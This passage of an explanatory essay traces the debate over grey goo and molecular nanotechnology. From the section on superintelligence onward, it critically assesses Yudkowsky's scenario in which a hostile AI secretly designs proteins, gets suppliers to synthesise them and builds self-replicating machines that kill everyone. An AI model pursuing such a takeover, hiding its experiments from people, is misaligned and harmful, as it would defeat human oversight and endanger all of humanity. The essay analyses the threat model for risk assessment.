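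Phoenix and Drexler's paper answers Joy's remark about laboratories well, but not his wider concern that new technologies would let small groups of people do enormous harm. Joy soon joined the search for safeguards. At a workshop in May 2000 he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful. By late 2003 he was saying that the technologies would not stop on their own and that people should "give the good guys a head start".

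Comments by Prince Charles in 2003 led to headlines in Britain about robots turning the planet into grey goo, a member of the official working group on nanotechnology recalled in Physics World. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had set up the group to study the whole field. Many participants at one of its workshops thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003).

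That opinion was too strong, since no known physical law forbids such machines. The working group was more careful in its final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), which appeared in July, a few weeks after Phoenix and Drexler's paper. The group had heard no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future, and it wanted regulators to focus on more pressing problems, above all the possible effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment.

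### Drexler's regrets, and what he had to gain

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the dangers. But he wished he had chosen a name "less appealingly alliterative" than "grey goo", and thought "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He would also have started describing desktop factories sooner, to replace the image of swarming robots with that of a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

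He complained that the press had muddled his change of view. One Australian newspaper quoted him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, then reported two sentences later that it might produce powerful weapons.

Drexler and Phoenix both had reasons to want the fear to go away. Drexler believed that talk of grey goo had hindered research, and his Foresight Institute issued its own press release, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), about the paper. Phoenix's organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, worried that people would criticise or fear molecular manufacturing because they thought it required "nanobots", as its *Nanobots Not Needed* explains.

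Their interest is a reason to doubt their confidence about what people would want to build, but it doesn't weaken the technical argument, since anyone can check whether a factory needs to gather materials from its surroundings. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology claimed that developing molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of an accident at any point, which the argument doesn't support. The claim would be true only if everyone built factories and nobody experimented with replicators that could survive outdoors.

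### Building one on purpose

Phoenix and Drexler never claimed that grey goo was impossible, but Phoenix said it could come only from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process". He was more worried that factories would produce ordinary weapons in enormous quantities and set off an arms race. Governments would find such weapons easier to control than grey goo, and therefore easier to justify using.

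Someone might still want to build grey goo. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought it had almost no military or commercial value, but that a blackmailer could use it because even one outbreak would be expensive to clean up. The center also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, like those who release computer viruses to see what happens. If one person published a working design, others could release modified versions without fully understanding them.

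Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine, and in 2000 Freitas had called for an international moratorium on foraging replicators. A ban would discourage companies and most researchers, and would also make accidents with outdoor machines less likely. But Jacobstein pointed out that a ban 99.99% of people obeyed could leave the technology to the remaining 0.01%. He thought a sophisticated group of terrorists might be able to build a replicator that spread in the wild, though only with considerable difficulty. A hostile AI that was much better at engineering might find it easier.

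## Whether a superintelligent AI could build such machines

The idea that a hostile AI would make molecular machines comes mainly from Yudkowsky. Unlike Drexler's grey goo, his machines would follow an AI's instructions and could use sunlight and air instead of consuming forests. But they would still have to copy themselves in the open environment, so his scenario requires most of what grey goo requires, plus an AI that can design the machines and get the first ones built.

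### The scenario from 2008 to 2025

Yudkowsky (2008) described an early version in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, an AI learns to predict how proteins fold, designs some that work together, and has ordinary suppliers make the molecules. These form simple machinery that is soft and wet like a cell's but that the AI can control. The AI uses it to build better machinery, and repeats this until it has stiff machines of the kind Drexler described.

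Yudkowsky imagined that all this might take about a week. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, a week would feel like about 19,000 years. He added that this was only the scenario he had thought of, and that with that much time he might think of a better one.

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, the last generation of machines became "diamondoid bacteria", which would build themselves from elements in the air, spread around the world and kill everybody at the same moment. He called this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much. Chemists and biologists do not use the term "diamondoid bacteria". The pseudonymous physicist titotal investigated the scenario in 2023, in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, and found no use of the phrase before Yudkowsky tweeted it in September 2021.

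Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately leave such machines out of the AI takeover story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They discuss them in the book's online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Because ribosomes build proteins that help to make harder materials such as bone and wood, Yudkowsky and Soares think a genome could almost certainly specify a tiny arm that moves single atoms. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out how to build machines of Drexler's kind.

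They also cite Freitas for machines that would black out the sky in less than three days while consuming the biosphere. This conflates two of his scenarios, since the dust that blocks the Sun would build itself from air, not living things.

### What AI has done with proteins

The early steps of the scenario look much more plausible than they did in 2008. Some critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how a protein folds, because its chain of amino acids could take so many shapes. If each of 100 links could take only three positions, the chain could fold in 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways.

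In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements could, but it had learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over several decades. Its success shows that an AI can learn a great deal from existing data. No comparable collection of data exists for the chemical reactions that would build stiff machines.

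Designing a protein is the reverse problem: the designer starts with a job and looks for a chain that will do it. The usual test is whether the new protein sticks to a chosen target molecule. In 2023, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published a program called RFdiffusion. Across five targets, 19% of its designs worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of the laboratory's older method. For BindCraft, published in 2025, between 10% and 100% of designs worked, depending on the target, and the average was 46%.

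Suppose that a simple machine needs 20 new proteins, that each design has a 46% chance of working, and that the chances are independent. An AI that ordered one design for each part would succeed with probability

0.46²⁰ ≈ 0.00000018,

or about one in 5.6 million. If it ordered ten designs for each part and tested them all, the chance of finding a working version of every part would be

(1 − 0.54¹⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.96.

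An AI whose designs worked 99% of the time could skip the tests and still succeed about 82% of the time. A better designer therefore needs fewer experiments, but still needs some until its designs are very reliable. Sticking to a target is also much easier than gripping a molecule, moving it, making it react and letting it go, as the parts of an assembler must do.

AI has gone beyond designing single proteins. In 2025, an AI model generated complete viral genomes, which shows that it can design many parts that work together. However, those viruses still needed living bacteria to copy them.

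Automated laboratories could do some of the testing. Robots already carry out long series of experiments in chemistry and biology, and in some laboratories an AI chooses each experiment based on the results of the previous one. People still supply the materials, maintain the equipment and work out what went wrong. An AI that controlled such a laboratory would make faster progress, but its experiments would still take time, and people might notice them.

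### From proteins to stiff machines

Nobody has yet used protein machinery to build stiff machinery. Proteins can guide the making of harder materials, such as bone and wood, but cells produce these in bulk rather than placing each atom with an arm, and no known organism makes diamond.

A soft arm would also have poor aim. Drexler's stiff arm wobbles by about 0.013 nanometres at room temperature. An arm 100 times less stiff would wobble ten times as much and, by the same formula, would end up nearer to the wrong site about a third of the time. Enzymes avoid this problem by wrapping around the molecules they work on, but each enzyme has to fit its own reaction. titotal asked why anyone would expect a wiggly biological machine to hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does.

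Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nature's failure to produce a suitable arm is weak evidence that one can't be built, because an unfinished arm is useless, so evolution could not build one in stages. If an arm needed five new genes and each was present in a tenth of a population, only one organism in 100,000 would have them all. Evolution is also slow, and by their formula a mutation that improves reproduction by 3% takes about 770 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. (They give 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but the same formula gives about 920.) Their reply answers the argument from nature's failure but doesn't include a design for an arm.

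The people who tried hardest to produce one were the members of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. titotal describes their plan, which had four stages:

1. Demonstrate mechanosynthesis with diamond.
2. Use it to assemble complicated structures under the control of a program.
3. Run the process many times in parallel.
4. Build a nanofactory that could make many products, including another nanofactory.

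They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. They received much less money than they wanted, and by 2023 they had not completed the first stage. As far as titotal could tell, all their listed publications were theoretical, including about a dozen scientific journal papers. The only experimental group to join them was Moriarty's at Nottingham.

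In 2023 titotal therefore called the research "fairly dead" and guessed that, at the rate of progress then, molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it ever arrived. But titotal did not consider the project pseudoscience or a waste, since most good ideas fail when somebody tries them.

The 2026 experiments by CBN Nano Technologies change part of this verdict. titotal had written that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and the company has now reported doing it many times. The field was evidently more active than its journal articles suggested. One enthusiast wrote in a mailing-list post, *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, that the carbon paper seemed to prove the sceptics wrong, and then asked a chatbot to check the paper's quality. The enthusiasm is understandable but goes too far, because even if other laboratories confirm the results,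 they amount to roughly the first of the Collaboration's four stages, on extremely cold silicon instead of diamond.

The new results also say little in favour of Yudkowsky's route, because the company did not start from proteins.

### How far thinking can replace experiment

The main disagreement is about how much a superintelligence could work out without running experiments. titotal expected experiments to delay it, because somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. Their example is a shopper who spends two hours riding a horse to and from a shop and one hour choosing food. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast cuts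 the trip from three hours to 1.2.

The same arithmetic applies to research. If a project takes time *T*, a fraction *f* of that time goes on waiting for experiments, and an AI does all the thinking *s* times faster, the project now takes

*T* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*).

This example uses titotal's 60 years and a hypothetical AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than people do. The last column of the table shows the result if the AI also makes the experiments ten times faster.

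| Share of time spent waiting for experiments | Faster thinking alone | Experiments ten times faster too |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 7 months |
| 1% | 7 months | 24 days |

The thinking would take only about two days. To finish in a week, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, the AI would have to do all its experiments in the remaining five days.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI could shorten the wait by getting more out of old data, replacing one slow test with many quick ones, or building a device that works whichever of its guesses is right. They point out that engineers test software constantly because testing is cheap, but plan space probes with great care because they cannot easily send another. The comparison is fair, although engineers also test a probe's parts on the ground for years before launch.

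Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers confirmed during the 1919 eclipse that the Sun bends starlight as the theory predicts, but careful physicists already had good reason to believe the theory because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit known for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares say the test took eight years, presumably counting from Einstein's first prediction in 1911. That prediction was half the right size, and Einstein corrected it in 1915 through further reasoning, which supports their case. But anything an AI had built that relied on the 1911 figure would not have worked.

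Physicists have known the basic equations of chemistry since the 1920s. In principle, an AI could predict any reaction by solving them, but the exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of electrons grows. Chemists therefore use approximations. With the most common one, a system with ten times as many atoms takes about 1,000 times as long to calculate. titotal noted that accurate simulations can already occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. Machine-learning models can approximate the results of these calculations thousands of times faster, but they reproduce any errors in their training data.

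The common approximations are often wrong by 0.1 electronvolts or more. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in an energy barrier makes the predicted speed of a reaction wrong by a factor of about 50. The gap between the two competing bonds in the carbon experiment was smaller than this error, at about 0.06 electronvolts.

A clever designer might avoid reactions where the right and wrong outcomes need nearly the same energy. If a wrong reaction needed only 0.8 electronvolts more than the right one, instead of Drexler's 0.9, mistakes would be about 50 times as common but still extremely rare. An AI could therefore tolerate imperfect simulations if it could find enough reactions with wide energy margins. Nobody knows whether enough such reactions exist to build a whole machine.

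Simulation also cannot reveal factors the designer left out. An AI might have foreseen that CBN's carbon tool would often tear atoms out of bare silicon, but it could not deduce from the laws of physics that a particular batch of chemicals was contaminated. One critic of Yudkowsky's scenario compares the problem to particle physics, where researchers need an accelerator because no amount of ordinary data contains the answer. The critic doubts that even 10,000 parallel attempts would be enough to invent a completely new type of molecular machine.

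That comparison is probably too strong, since the laws governing chemistry are known and the laws of physics at very high energies are not. But it does apply to facts about particular materials and equipment that nobody has measured.

Others doubt the claim about timing for a different reason. Weaker AIs will probably have changed the world before any AI can design such machines, and some may help people build defences. An AI working secretly on molecular machines would then face opponents better prepared than we are today. This is plausible if progress is gradual, but much less so if one AI suddenly moves far ahead of the rest.

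Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) suggests making the argument less vague by choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. Epoch AI's researchers could name only one public example, a study of solar power. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects molecular nanotechnology or something similar within a year or two of having a vast population of superhuman AIs, but Epoch AI's researchers point out that people have studied how capable the AIs might be far more than how hard the technology is.

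People have calculated what a technology could do long before anyone built it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI's researchers, who cite such precedents, admit that they picked successful cases. The outcome is still unknown for Freitas's artificial red blood cell, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe at length. Freitas calculated in 1998 that a tiny diamond or sapphire-like container filled with gas at 1,000 atmospheres could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that building one is "another matter entirely".

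Whether a superintelligence could ever build self-copying molecular machines is an open question. The claim that it could do so within days, with hardly any experiments, is conjecture.

### Whether the example matters

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument about AI does not depend on nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could defeat humanity in other ways. On their view, people should still worry about superintelligence even if it could not use nanotechnology against them.

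Critics answer that people choose their best examples, so if a superintelligent AI could not build self-replicating machines, we should worry a little less about AI. If ten proposed ways for an AI to cause a catastrophe all proved impossible, it would be odd to remain exactly as worried as before.

The critics are right, but the effect may be small. Suppose somebody thinks there is an 80% chance that a superintelligence could find some overwhelming technology, and that if it could, there is a 60% chance that molecular machines would be one such technology. If she then learns that those machines are impossible, her 80% should fall to

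(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 62%.

If she had given molecular machines only a 10% chance of being among the successful technologies, her 80% would fall to about 78%. The more she had relied on the example, the more her estimate would fall.

Criticism by titotal showed that the machines are difficult for people to build, which is much weaker than showing that they are impossible. Yudkowsky had presented them as an illustration since 2008, so he did not invent that defence after the criticism. But in 2022 he described them as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, a stronger claim than the "best guess" of 2025.

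The defence protects the wider argument about AI, but it doesn't make grey goo more plausible. If a hostile AI could win by some other method, it would have less need to invent a self-copying machine. For example, several people replied to titotal that an AI could use heavily modified bacteria instead of diamondoid machines. They may be right about the danger, but such an AI would not have built the machines that Drexler described.

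### What Drexler thinks now

Drexler is more hopeful about the technology than titotal, and less interested in its use by a hostile AI. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, he argues that deep learning, the method behind AlphaFold, has opened a path to useful molecular machinery through protein engineering, close to a route he proposed in a 1981 paper. In another version of the post, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he notes that a structure can be atomically precise without being built one atom at a time. Chemists already make precise molecules by joining smaller ones.

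He tells readers that they can ignore these prospects for most practical purposes. He wants governments to rethink their AI policies, and believes that AI's more ordinary effects are reason enough. His recent essays, which he publishes as *AI Prospects*, are mostly about the organisation of AI systems and cooperation between rival powers. In one, he warns against staking the future on winning an AI arms race.

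*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a longtime reader, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as central to Drexler's thinking. He therefore has less reason than Yudkowsky to imagine a single artificial mind that plots against humanity. But he has not given up on molecular manufacturing. In 2024 he launched MSEP.one, free software meant to help people improve their designs for molecular manufacturing, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024).

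Drexler's past forecasts suggest that people should not rely on his timing, though they are poor evidence about what chemistry allows. In 1995 he predicted that complete molecular assemblers would exist by 2026 and that a substantial part of the economy would by then be outside the solar system. A commenter on a forum copy of the guide *How and why to read Drexler on AI* reports that he came last in an evaluation of seven futurists' predictions from that year. The same commenter credits him with foreseeing a worldwide hypertext system in 1986.

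### Expert estimates and official lists

In July 2008, people at a conference in Oxford on global catastrophes gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, some of which were:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
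| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The participants thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction, and ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident. Phoenix and Drexler also considered deliberate use a greater danger than accidents. But Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results cautiously. The survey was informal and left out people who gave no answer, some of whom may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes may also worry about them more than other experts do. The estimates date from 2008 and are too old to use as present-day ones.

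Charitable funders later looked at the subject too. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* says the technology could make weapons much cheaper and easier to produce. It concludes that grey goo would require deliberate design, and that it is highly uncertain whether anyone could make it.

Nanotechnology has largely disappeared from official lists of AI dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led with more than 100 other experts, has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI, but none on nanotechnology. The leading companies' risk frameworks also set no threshold for molecular nanotechnology. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, cyberattack and the ability of AI to improve itself. Google DeepMind's also covers nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation, while Anthropic has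 concentrated on weapons and on AI that automates AI research.

This is good evidence that today's AI developers do not consider molecular machines an urgent danger. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the frameworks mainly cover harms that developers can test for now or expect fairly soon. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's route would have to start with proteins, so tests of its biological abilities might give some warning, even though they were not designed to detect diamondoid machines.
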